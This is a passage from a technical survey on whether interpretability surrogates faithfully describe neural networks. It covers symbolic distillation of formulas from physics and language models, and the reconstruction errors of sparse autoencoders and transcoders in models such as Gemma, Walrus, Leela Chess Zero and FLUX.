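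### Training a surrogate on responses to changes

A surrogate is more likely to respond as the original network does if it is trained on examples of those responses. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, tried this with language models that predict the star rating of a restaurant review. They used reviews that people had edited to change one aspect at a time, such as from good service to bad. One of their two kinds of surrogate starts as a copy of the original network and reserves a block of its hidden numbers for each of four aspects: food, service, ambience and noise.

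The surrogate learns to match the original network's output on each unedited review. Its training also includes interventions. For example, Wu and colleagues run the surrogate on a review that praises the service, but overwrite the surrogate's service block with the values from another review that criticises the service. The surrogate's output must then match the original network's prediction for a version of the first review edited to criticise the service. The surrogate receives information about the edit only through the service block, so this block has to hold the information about service that affects the prediction.

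Wu and colleagues then measured how far the surrogate's predicted change in the original network's output scores was from the actual change, where 0 would be perfect. For an original network based on the language model GPT-2, the average error was 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier method. Having the larger model GPT-3 write an edited review and running the original network on it did nearly as well (0.43). The surrogate predicted its own responses to edited reviews more accurately, with an error of 0.36.

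All of these interventions on the original network changed its input, not its activations. A perfect score would therefore show how the network responds to edited reviews, but not that it has a service block of its own. In a sample review, Wu and colleagues traced how each word affected the output through each block. In the surrogate, "loud" had the strongest negative effect through the noise block. The original network showed no such pattern at the same place, which suggests that the training created this separation. Input edits also could not distinguish a from b unless some edited input made them unequal. Wu and colleagues suggest using the surrogate in place of the original network, since it predicts ratings about equally well. Intervening on its blocks would then change the network in use.

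### Certifying a network through its sparse autoencoder

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, prove a bound that uses averages and holds for new data. They splice a sparse autoencoder into a language model and ask whether the spliced model's performance can guarantee anything about the original's. Performance here means the average loss, in bits, when the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A lower loss is better. With R for the expected loss on new text, their bound is

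R(original) ≤ R(spliced) + gap + Δη.

The gap is the average absolute difference between the two models' losses on the same text. The spliced model in this formula may use only dictionary directions that were active on a separate calibration dataset, and η is the probability that a new text needs other directions. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Further terms account for the limited test sample and shrink as the sample grows.

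The proof assumes that the test texts are independent samples from the same source as the new text, and that the model, the autoencoder and the permitted directions are all fixed before testing. It also requires a limit on the loss, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtain by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess over all tokens. They count a certificate as informative if the bound is lower than the loss of uniform guessing, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The table shows their results for autoencoders at four of this model's layers. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits.

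| Layer | Gap (bits) | Bound with unlimited test data (bits) | Same most likely next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

No amount of test data would make the certificate informative at layers 4 to 16. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that early layers had larger reconstruction errors and that the layers after them amplified these errors more. This pattern was much weaker in GPT-2 Small. Being informative is a weak requirement, because the certificate can meet it at layer 20 even though the spliced and original models agree on the most likely next token only 36% of the time.

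Testing the original model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss than the certificate does, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out. With about 5,000 test texts, the direct bound is 5.59 bits, compared with 8.24 bits through the autoencoder at layer 30. The bound through the autoencoder is meant to test whether the autoencoder preserves enough information for prediction. They say explicitly that their result does not cover the meaning or causal role of individual dictionary directions. It involves no interventions, so the surrogate that outputs a would have a gap of zero and pass as easily as one that outputs b.

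Researchers who use transcoders often want to know the causal role of individual directions. Suppose a transcoder approximates a layer's output as a sum of terms zᵢDᵢ, where Dᵢ is a dictionary direction and zᵢ its coefficient. A later transcoder's coefficient depends on this output through a weight vector u. The direct contribution of direction i is then zᵢ(Dᵢ · u), and researchers use these contributions to draw a diagram of the computation. The warning from Shi and colleagues about unbounded distortion applies here, because the part of the output that the transcoder omits, e, contributes e · u, which can be as large as |e||u|. If |e||u| is larger than a contribution in the diagram, the omitted part could cancel or outweigh that contribution. An average reconstruction score doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't limit the size of e on a given input or measure its alignment with u.

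## Does a distilled formula describe the network or the physical system?

A formula distilled from a network can match the network, the physical system or both. Let y be the true value of a quantity, f the network's prediction of it and s the formula's. Then

s − y = (s − f) + (f − y).

The left side is the formula's error in describing the physical system. On the right, s − f is its error in describing the network, and f − y is the network's own error. If the network's error is small, the formula's two errors are almost equal. But wherever the network is wrong, no formula can match both the network and the physical system.

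### The steps of symbolic distillation

Symbolic distillation fits short formulas to a network component's recorded inputs and outputs, then replaces the component with one of them. Cranmer and colleagues introduced it for graph networks, and Tan and colleagues turned it into general software. The sample inputs usually come from the data, but the recorded outputs come from the network, so the search for a formula never uses the true values. Cranmer and colleagues afterwards refit the formulas' constants to the true values, because the errors of separately fitted formulas accumulate. Tan and colleagues' software can instead hold the formula fixed and continue training the rest of the network on the data.

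Both teams choose a formula by weighing its error against its complexity. Complexity is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula, with some operations, such as sines, counting extra. Each candidate's score is the drop in the logarithm of the error from the next simpler candidate, divided by the increase in complexity. For one message component of a pruned graph network, the errors were 0.0513 at complexity 14, 0.0260 at 16, 0.0128 at 18 and 0.0125 at 20. The last three candidates score 0.34, 0.35 and 0.01, so the rule selects the formula at complexity 18. That formula is proportional to m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³, the correct form for a 1/r² force. The candidate at complexity 20 matches the network slightly better, so choosing the simpler formula favours a plausible law over the network's small departures from it.

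The rule can also reject a correct formula. When Tan and colleagues distilled a small language model's answers to three-digit multiplications, the candidates included the correct formula, x₀x₁, but the rule selected x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀). Since sin x₀ completes a cycle about every six units of x₀, the extra term is more likely a fit to scattered errors than a step in the model's arithmetic.

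Some researchers also use data to choose between formulas. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) distils models of how a system changes over time. In one case, the search favoured a formula of complexity 30, but a formula of complexity 23 produced simulated trajectories closer to the data. The paper also reports that a distilled formula agreed closely with its network in the regions that matter for the paper's purpose, with some local deviations.

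Which error matters depends on the formula's purpose. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) studies the network itself, a classifier that distinguishes sprays of particles started by quarks from those started by gluons. The aim is to express the classifier's decisions in known physical quantities, so a formula that classified better but did not match the network's decisions would be a worse result.

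Cranmer and colleagues treat the network mainly as a tool for finding laws. If a law has two parts and each has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. If the network has already separated the parts, each can be searched on its own, which leaves two billion candidates in total.

### The density around dark-matter halos

Cranmer and colleagues applied the procedure to a problem with no known exact formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict the overdensity δ at each halo, which is how far the local density exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. The data came from one simulation of the Universe with 215,854 halos. A graph network linked halos within about 150 million light years of each other, and an L1 penalty left its messages with a single informative component. Symbolic regression on the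 network's two parts gave

δᵢ ≈ C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇).

Here Mᵢ is the halo's mass, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between them and the Cs are constants. Heavy, nearby neighbours raise the predicted density most, as one would expect. With its constants refitted to the simulation, the formula had an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up all the mass within a fixed distance. A version of the distilled formula that used speeds instead of masses had an error of 0.120.

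They then repeated the whole procedure without the densest 20% of halos, those with δ above 1. The search returned a formula of the same form, and they fitted its constants to the remaining halos. The table gives the average absolute errors.

| | Halos used in training | Densest 20%, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula is less accurate than the network on halos like those in the training data, but its error on the dense halos is 37% lower than the network's, which is a good result for physics. This is probably because networks of this kind typically extrapolate linearly, as Cranmer and colleagues note, whereas the formula remains nonlinear in mass and distance.

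The formula describes the network poorly on the dense halos. All four numbers compare predictions with the simulation, but they also limit how closely the formula and the network can agree. By the triangle inequality, the average of |s − f| is at least the difference between the two average errors, which is 0.018 on the training halos and 0.053 on the dense ones. Someone who used the formula to judge how the network handles dense halos would expect an average error of 0.089 instead of the true 0.142, because the formula does not share the network's failure there.

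Refitting the constants further separates the formula from the network, which then supplies only the formula's form. Fitting the constants to the network's outputs instead would probably make the formula more faithful to the network. Comparing the predictions of the formula and the network on the dense halos would measure how much they disagree.

### Chaotic dynamics

Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos:

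du/dt = 10(v − u), dv/dt = u(28 − w) − v, dw/dt = uv − 2.7w.

They simulated one long trajectory and mixed its three variables into ten observed numbers with a random linear map. Their network compresses the ten numbers linearly to three, computes the rates of change of those three, and converts the rates back to ten numbers. The compression to three numbers is a built-in bottleneck, and the formulas replace only the small nonlinear network after it.

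On the half of the trajectory reserved for testing, the original network had a mean squared error of 8.18. Substituting the formulas raised the error to 15.65, and further training of the linear layers around them reduced it to 12.66. All three errors are small compared with the variance of 8,631. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square difference between the network and the formulas before that further training was between 1.1 and 6.8, compared with a standard deviation of 93, so the formulas describe the network quite well on this trajectory.

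On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the formulas instead had a substantially lower average error than the network, both before and after the further training. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted its single training trajectory and learned piecewise rules that fail elsewhere. If so, the formulas missed those rules, which improved their predictions on new trajectories but made them a poor description of what the network does there.

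The distilled formulas also differ from the Lorenz equations. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the network's arbitrary coordinates. But two of the three formulas contain terms with three factors, such as x₁x₂². The Lorenz equations never multiply more than two variables together, and a linear change of coordinates cannot introduce three-factor terms, so these must come from errors in the network or in the search.

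### Networks trained with the governing equation

A physics-informed network learns from both data and a known equation, because its training penalises predictions that violate the equation. Tan and colleagues trained three such networks on only ten data points each, then distilled them using 5,000 of their predictions.

| System | Exact solution | Distilled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(πx)·exp(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x)·exp(−1.981t) |
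| Travelling wave | sin(πx)·cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x)·cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005·exp(−2t)·cos(19.90t − 0.10) | exp(−2.000t)·cos(19.625t) |

These comparisons are with the exact solutions, so they measure agreement with the physical system. The formulas probably also match the networks closely, since the search fitted them to the networks' predictions and the result is almost exactly right. This is the easy case in which f − y is small. However, much of the accuracy came from the equations, since ordinary networks trained on the same ten points predicted much worse.

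The remaining differences are harder to interpret. The true diffusivity in the heat equation is 0.200. The network learned it as an adjustable number and arrived at 0.196, while the decay rate in the formula implies 0.201. Both values could describe the network accurately. The adjustable number appears only in the training penalty and is not used to compute temperatures, so the network's temperatures could decay at the rate in the formula. The formula's closer match to the true value therefore doesn't show that it corrected the network.

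For the oscillator, the formula's frequency is 1.4% too low. Tan and colleagues report formulas of complexity 13, and including the small phase shift of 0.10, which these formulas omit, would raise the complexity to 15. A lower frequency compensates for the missing shift early on, when the swings are largest. Fitting the same short formula to the exact solution would also give a frequency of about 19.7. A constant in a distilled formula can partly compensate for terms the formula omits, so the low value doesn't show that the network learned the wrong frequency.

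### Formulas inside a language model

Tan and colleagues also replaced blocks of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with formulas to try to speed it up. Each block takes in and returns 1,536 numbers, which is too many for symbolic regression, so they kept only the 32 directions in which the inputs varied most and the 8 in which the outputs varied most. They then searched for 8 formulas in 32 variables.

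They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The original model's perplexity was 10.79. The table shows how much perplexity rose when they used the formulas, when they reduced the dimensions but still ran the original blocks, and when they removed the blocks.

| Blocks changed | Formulas | Reduced dimensions only | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
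| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

When only one block is replaced, reducing the dimensions accounts for the entire loss. But removing the block altogether raises perplexity by only 0.565, so the formulas recover only about a fifth of its contribution. Tan and colleagues also started with the blocks whose replacement did the least damage. For the model's second block, reducing the dimensions raised perplexity by 4.8, while the formulas raised it by 1,982.

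Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, not how closely its predictions match the original model's. Any rise proves some disagreement with the original, but the disagreement may be large even when the rise is small. With seven or more blocks changed, the formulas do much better than the reduced blocks they were fitted to imitate, so the two must behave differently.

In another test, Tan and colleagues did score formulas directly against a network. They trained networks to predict house prices and concrete strength, then fitted a separate formula to the network's outputs around each of five points per dataset. On fresh points nearby, the R² between formula and network ranged from −0.74 to 0.81. It was below 0 in four of the ten cases, so a constant would have matched the network better there. The formulas still matched the network better than linear fits, whose R² was below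 −6 in nine cases.

### Force laws that change from sample to sample

Distillation can also fail to find a plausible law in an accurate network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its R² on new systems was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stand still.

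The network outputs positions, so Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the strength of the force on a planet. They trained it on 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two moments from each of 1,000 test systems. Then they took 1,000 of the network's force predictions on the test systems and searched for a formula that would give them from the true masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). None was Newton's law, m₁m₂/r².

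As a check, they repeated the search on a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and relied on the two most similar training examples. The search recovered Newton's law from this predictor's output in all five samples. This shows that the search can find the law when predictions follow it, which is good evidence that the transformer's force predictions did not follow Newton's law.

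Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. But its weights were the same for all five samples, so there was only one function to describe. The formulas suggest that the search found no good short description of that function. If m₁ is the planet's mass, as the notation implies, it was at most a thousandth of the Sun's. Then cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is practically constant, and 1/m₁ is so large that the sine varies almost randomly from planet to planet.

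The task was also harder for the transformer than for the simple predictor, which received the masses directly. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the transformer could hardly infer it from the positions, although the two labelled moments from each test system supplied some of this information. The search still failed in a variant with two bodies of similar mass, whose motions reveal more about their masses, returning m₁/exp(r). These formulas describe a network retrained to output forces, so they can't show how the original network predicted positions.

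The original network may have used something other than forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the released transformer and found that they could only roughly decode a planet's coordinates from the vectors representing its input positions (R² of about 0.86). They argue that the network could not compute distances or forces without accurate coordinates. But later layers could recover the coordinates nonlinearly, and the network's accurate predictions suggest that it had precise information about position in some form.

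Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on single orbits, with continuous coordinates and noise added to the inputs. When a network received only the last two positions, linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) but the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). When it received 100 past positions, the probes recovered the force less well (about 0.9) and quantities such as the ellipse's length and width almost perfectly (0.998). The networks given more past positions also predicted more accurately. Probes show what information can be decoded from a network, not whether the network uses it, but these results suggest that an accurate network can predict an orbit by continuing an ellipse. A formula search restricted to masses and distance couldn't describe that method, which depends on the orbit's earlier positions.

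### Training the network to be easier to distil

Tan and colleagues warn that a network may spread one function over several components, so that a formula for any one component captures only part of it. They recommend constraining the network during training, as in the graph networks whose messages had to match the forces in size. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) argue that ordinary networks learn functions too jagged for a short formula to fit. They tried a more general constraint, a training penalty on how steeply the output changes with the inputs.

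The tests covered 20 datasets, on subjects ranging from airfoil noise to house prices, with 50 trials on each. Formulas distilled from the smoother networks had an R² that was on average 0.053 higher than that of formulas distilled from ordinary networks. A penalty on the maximum factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector gave a gain of 0.036. Three datasets contributed more than half of the total gain. These scores measure how well the formulas fit the data, so they don't show whether the formulas agree with the networks.

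A formula may also agree better with a smoother network. Suppose the formula and the network differ by at most δ on the sampled inputs, and their slopes never exceed Lₛ and L_f, respectively. At a distance d from the nearest sample, they can differ by at most δ + (Lₛ + L_f)d. A smoother network has a smaller L_f, so agreement on the samples puts a tighter limit on the difference at inputs in between.

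But that agreement is with a different network. On the house-price data, one setting of the penalty cut the network's average sensitivity to its inputs from 34.9 to 0.39, and its R² fell from 0.771 to 0.559. Given those scores, the two networks' predictions must differ by at least 0.19 standard deviations (root mean square). The formula is still post-hoc in the sense that Dhar and colleagues fit it after training, and the smoother network has no bottleneck. But the formula is a surrogate for the wrong network if the goal is to understand an existing one. Researchers who can use the smoother network instead avoid this problem, but they lose some accuracy and still have to measure how closely the formula follows that network.

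## What does a sparse dictionary leave out of a network's activations?

Symbolic regression suits components with few inputs and outputs, but one layer of a large network can produce thousands of numbers. Researchers usually decompose activations this large with a sparse dictionary instead. The dictionary's learned directions, called features, become the surrogate's variables, and the reconstruction error e is the part of the activation they miss. This error is best understood in language models, where it affects the output and doesn't disappear as the dictionary grows.

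### Training a sparse dictionary

In the notation used earlier, a sparse autoencoder computes

z = σ(U(h − c) + b) and ĥ = Dz + c.

The columns of D are the features' directions, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to minimise the average of

|h − ĥ|² + S(z),

where S is a penalty for using many features at once. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, study two common versions. In a TopK autoencoder, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so S isn't needed. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, σ keeps every entry above a learned threshold, and S is proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients.

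For a transcoder, let x be a layer's input and y its output. It computes

z = σ(Ux + b) and ŷ = Dz + c,

and training minimises |y − ŷ|² + S(z).

Using fewer features at a time makes an activation easier to read but increases the reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is the sum of 50 features of equal strength, at right angles to one another. A dictionary that contains all 50 but can use only 32 at a time leaves 18/50, or 36%, of the activation's squared length unexplained. Enlarging the dictionary reduces this error only if the new directions combine several features that often occur together.

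### Three ways to score a dictionary

The fraction of variance unexplained does not determine how much the output changes after splicing, as in the earlier example of the small disturbance r. Engels and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoder errors in a language model did more damage than random changes of the same size. Later work found no extra damage when it compared the errors with differences between two real activations instead of random directions. The errors therefore seem to lie in directions that the network uses, as one would expect if they contain real information.

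Neither score shows whether the dictionary's directions are the ones the network uses in its computation. If two features always occur together with equal strength, a dictionary with a single direction for their sum reconstructs every activation as well as a dictionary with a direction for each. It also uses fewer coefficients, so training favours it. Directly measuring how well a dictionary recovers the true features requires a network whose features are known in advance.

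### A dictionary for a fluid model

In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) fitted a sparse autoencoder to Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. The research group Polymathic AI trained Walrus on 19 kinds of simulation, from ordinary fluids to plasmas. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald chose one of the simplest, a two-dimensional shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. Walrus receives six consecutive states of the simulation and predicts the next one.

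The autoencoder covers one layer in the 20th of Walrus's 40 blocks. This layer produces 2,816 numbers at each of 32 × 32 positions in the flow. The dictionary has 22,528 features, of which 32 are active at a time. To find features with a physical meaning, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared each feature with the flow's enstrophy, the squared rate of local rotation added up over the whole flow. They summed each feature's coefficients over all positions at each time step, then computed the rank correlation between these sums and enstrophy. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values.

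In Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's reference simulation, the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. To estimate what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values in time and took the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, 0.30, as a threshold. About 10% of all features, or more than 2,000, passed it. They take this as a sign that enstrophy does not single out particular features.

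The steady fall in enstrophy is another reason for caution. The simulated flow is two-dimensional, periodic and unforced, so its enstrophy can only fall. Rank correlation with a steadily falling quantity equals rank correlation with time counted backwards, so any feature that fades as the simulation proceeds will score highly, whether it responds to enstrophy, kinetic energy or the gradual mixing of the fluid. Shuffling removes this trend from the comparison, so the 0.30 threshold is too lenient. Ranking the features over all simulations gave a similar maximum of 0.88, but enstrophy falls in all of them. Comparing different simulations at the same time step would be a better test.

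Maps of where the features were active showed some consistency. Many followed one side of the boundary between two fluid layers, or the space between two boundaries. But a feature's pattern could change completely from one time step to the next, and similar vortices didn't reliably activate the same features. One feature covered a large central area throughout the reference simulation. In a simulation with a Reynolds number five times as high (a less viscous flow), it had a similar pattern at first and then disappeared.

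These results don't depend on how much of the layer the dictionary captures. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald plot the training losses for 16, 32 and 64 active features. These losses compare centred and rescaled activations with their reconstructions. Even with a low loss, the dictionary could omit small-scale motion if this contributes little to the variance of the activations. That matters for Walrus because its errors depend on scale. Its one-step predictions look perfect to the eye, but they have too little energy at medium scales and too much at small ones. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald connect some of these discrepancies to changes in which features are active, but a cause that lies in e would not appear among the features.

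### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels and colleagues took the error apart in 2024, using 329 published autoencoders for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. First, they looked for the matrix B that makes Bh as close as possible to e. This splits the error into two parts:

e = Bh + (e − Bh).

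The regression's prediction, Bh, is the linearly predictable part of the error e, and the remainder, e − Bh, is the nonlinear part. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. A similar regression for the squared length of e explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that length.

Features missing from the dictionary tend to produce error that a linear map can predict from the activation. Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature with direction d and coefficient a. The activation then contains ad, and so does the error. A weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover a, at least roughly, and multiplying the result by d predicts this part of the error.

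Next, they measured the nonlinear part as a fraction of the activation's variance, by computing how much of h remains unexplained when Bh is added to ĥ. This is roughly

(fraction of variance unexplained) × (1 − R² of the error regression).

In middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error, which the linear map did not predict, was about the same for dictionaries whose sizes differed by orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active features was similar. Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but the linear map predicted a smaller share of them, and the two effects cancelled. As an invented example, suppose a larger dictionary reduces the unexplained variance from 30% to 20%, and the linear map's R² falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The nonlinear part is then 0.30 × 0.4 = 12% of the variance for the smaller dictionary and 0.20 × 0.6 = 12% for the larger one.

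To separate out the absent features, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total error of dictionaries with w features:

E(w) = Aw^(−p) + E∞.

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, so they attribute it to features that a larger dictionary would learn. E∞ is the error that would remain with an infinitely large dictionary. It was higher than the nonlinear part N, so the difference E∞ − N is linearly predictable error that a larger dictionary alone would not remove. The estimate of the absent-feature part, unlike that of N, relies on extrapolation, because it assumes that the curve keeps its shape and N stays constant beyond the dictionaries they tested.

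Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear part barely shrinks as the dictionary grows because it contains few features still to be learned. When they trained new autoencoders on each part of the error separately, the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well and found features that were less interpretable. Some of the nonlinear part may also come from the limit on active features. In the example with 50 features, which 18 the dictionary leaves out depends on which others are stronger on that input, so no fixed linear map can fully predict the omitted features. Allowing more active features would reduce this error, but adding features to the dictionary would not. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part fell as the number of active features rose.

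Inserting either part of the error into the running model raised its prediction loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise. Choosing the coefficients more carefully after training hardly reduced the nonlinear part, but predicting it from the dictionaries of earlier layers reduced it more. Large dictionaries also tended to have their largest errors on the same tokens as small ones, so an average score can hide inputs on which dictionaries of every size do badly. If networks trained on physics behave the same way, these inputs could be particular states of a flow.

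### Better reconstruction without better predictions

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked whether a transcoder is better than the network's own units. They studied the MLPs of language models, the layers that process each token separately. An MLP computes thousands of intermediate numbers, its neurons, and outputs a sum of fixed directions, one per neuron, weighted by those numbers. It therefore already has the form of a dictionary, except that most neurons are active on most inputs.

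Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the MLP neurons with the largest values on each input, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. They counted a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate features. Without correction, this reconstructed the MLP's output poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons per MLP, the squared error was larger than the variance of the original output, so a constant would have been a better reconstruction. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the sparse output. Each map for this model has about 6.6 million weights, compared with over a billion in a transcoder with 262,144 features.

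They compared the two kinds of replacement model on reconstruction error and on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions and the original model's, which is 0 if the predictions agree exactly. The model with corrected neurons had a substantially higher reconstruction error than the one with transcoders, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Adding further terms to the correction reduced the reconstruction error but did not bring the predictions closer. The same pattern appeared in other models.

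Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. The comparison was not quite even, because they trained the corrections partly to reduce the same divergence they used to score them. Giving the transcoders the same correction would show how much of the difference comes from this. But the further terms had the same training and still improved only the reconstruction. This is good evidence that reconstruction can improve in ways that don't matter to the output, although it concerns the neuron models and not the transcoders directly.

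Shabalin and Piotrowski found more direct evidence in the transcoders' weights. Some transcoder features closely matched a single neuron, both in the inputs that activate them and in what they add to the output. In a Gemma 3 4B transcoder two thirds of the way through the model, these features made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all activations. The researchers then compared how small changes to the input affect the output of the transcoder and of the original layer. A score of 1 means the effects are identical up to scale. At one layer, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone scored the same, while the other features together scored about 0.05.

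Most of the other features also changed when training was repeated. Two transcoders with about a million features each, trained from different random starting points, shared only about 22,000 features, and nearly half of these matched neurons. Widening the dictionary from 32,000 to a million features only roughly doubled the number they shared. A feature that depends on the random starting point could still be useful for description, but it is weak evidence about what the original network computes.

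Transcoders did capture some things that single neurons did not. For 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair in early layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for the neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features, because a transcoder feature can detect something in the input even if the original layer has no corresponding unit.

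The network's own units would be a useful baseline for physical models too. In Walrus, for example, one could check whether any of the layer's 2,816 units tracks enstrophy as closely as the best of the 22,528 dictionary features.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which features a dictionary should find. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem by building sparsity into a small language model that writes children's stories. In each of the model's five layers, the MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to its output at each token. Each MLP's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known directions, which is the form that sparse autoencoders and transcoders assume.

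The experiment trained both kinds of dictionary on the model's layer 2 and gave each 8,192 features, so a perfect match was possible. It then found the dictionary direction closest to each true one and averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives results for different numbers of active features. The error is relative to the size of the layer's output.

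| Dictionary | Active features | Reconstruction error | Similarity to true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4 | 0.068 | 0.378 |
| Autoencoder | 8 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| Autoencoder | 16 | 0.025 | 0.469 |
| Transcoder | 4 | 0.024 | 0.661 |
| Transcoder | 8 | 0.009 | 0.709 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 0.007 | 0.720 |

With the correct number of active features, the autoencoder's error was under 4%, but the average similarity was only 0.464, an angle of about 62 degrees. A set of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24. The transcoder did much better, at 0.709, but that is still an angle of about 45 degrees. The score can also overstate how well the true directions were recovered, because several of them can share the same closest match and spurious dictionary directions don't lower it.

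Reconstruction error was a poor guide to how well a dictionary recovered the true directions. An autoencoder with 16 active features and a transcoder with four had nearly the same error, but the transcoder's directions were much closer to the true ones. Doubling the autoencoder's active features from eight to 16 cut its error by about a third but brought its directions almost no closer to the true ones. *Sparse Transformer* suggests that an autoencoder can reconstruct the outputs from convenient directions that the network doesn't use. A transcoder has less freedom because it must also predict the outputs from the inputs.

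It is unclear how far these numbers apply to networks trained on physics. The test model is small and satisfies the dictionaries' assumptions exactly. An ordinary network may not, so recovery might be worse there. The same work also compressed the sparse layer into an ordinary one with 1,024 neurons, each of which responded to a mixture of roughly 150 of the original neurons. Single neurons would not be the right units in such a layer either, so the neuron-like features that Shabalin and Piotrowski found stable need not be the basic features of every network.

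### Replacing many layers at once

A dictionary for one layer describes only one step of a network's computation, so researchers need surrogates for many layers to follow the whole process. Each module of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later modules take as input. If surrogates replace several modules, the later surrogates receive slightly wrong inputs and add errors of their own.

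*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted surrogates to every layer of a version of Leela Chess Zero that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Each of the network's 15 layers has an MLP and an attention module, which moves information between squares. The surrogates were transcoders for the MLPs and a sparse form of attention for the attention modules. Each had 16,384 features, with 30 active on each square, and explained more than 60% of the variance in its module's output, leaving up to 40% unexplained. The paper gives no score for the network with all 30 modules replaced together.

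Their causal tests instead change features inside the original network, which leaves the reconstruction error in place. In one position, White could checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than it gave a pawn capture. Removing the contribution of a feature that detected White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6%, and taking that pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. The close agreement is good evidence that this feature carries the pawn's influence on the decision, but weak evidence about the accuracy of the other features or of the surrogates as a whole.

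*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) measured the combined effect of many replacements in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns a written prompt into an image by refining random noise in four steps. The model's first 19 blocks process image and text in separate streams. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream's MLP in the first 16 blocks. Individually, the transcoders left 4% to 30% of the variance unexplained in the image stream and 0.1% to 1.1% in the text stream.

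They then replaced all 32 MLPs in all four steps and compared the results with the original model's on 512 prompts. The final latents, the compressed representations from which the model produces its images, had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original ones. At that similarity, even the best rescaling leaves 39% of the squared length unmatched. The new images kept the original composition and placement of objects but differed in textures, edges and small objects. These differences may be acceptable for studying how the model arranges a scene, but in a fluid simulation the small-scale details can determine how the flow develops.

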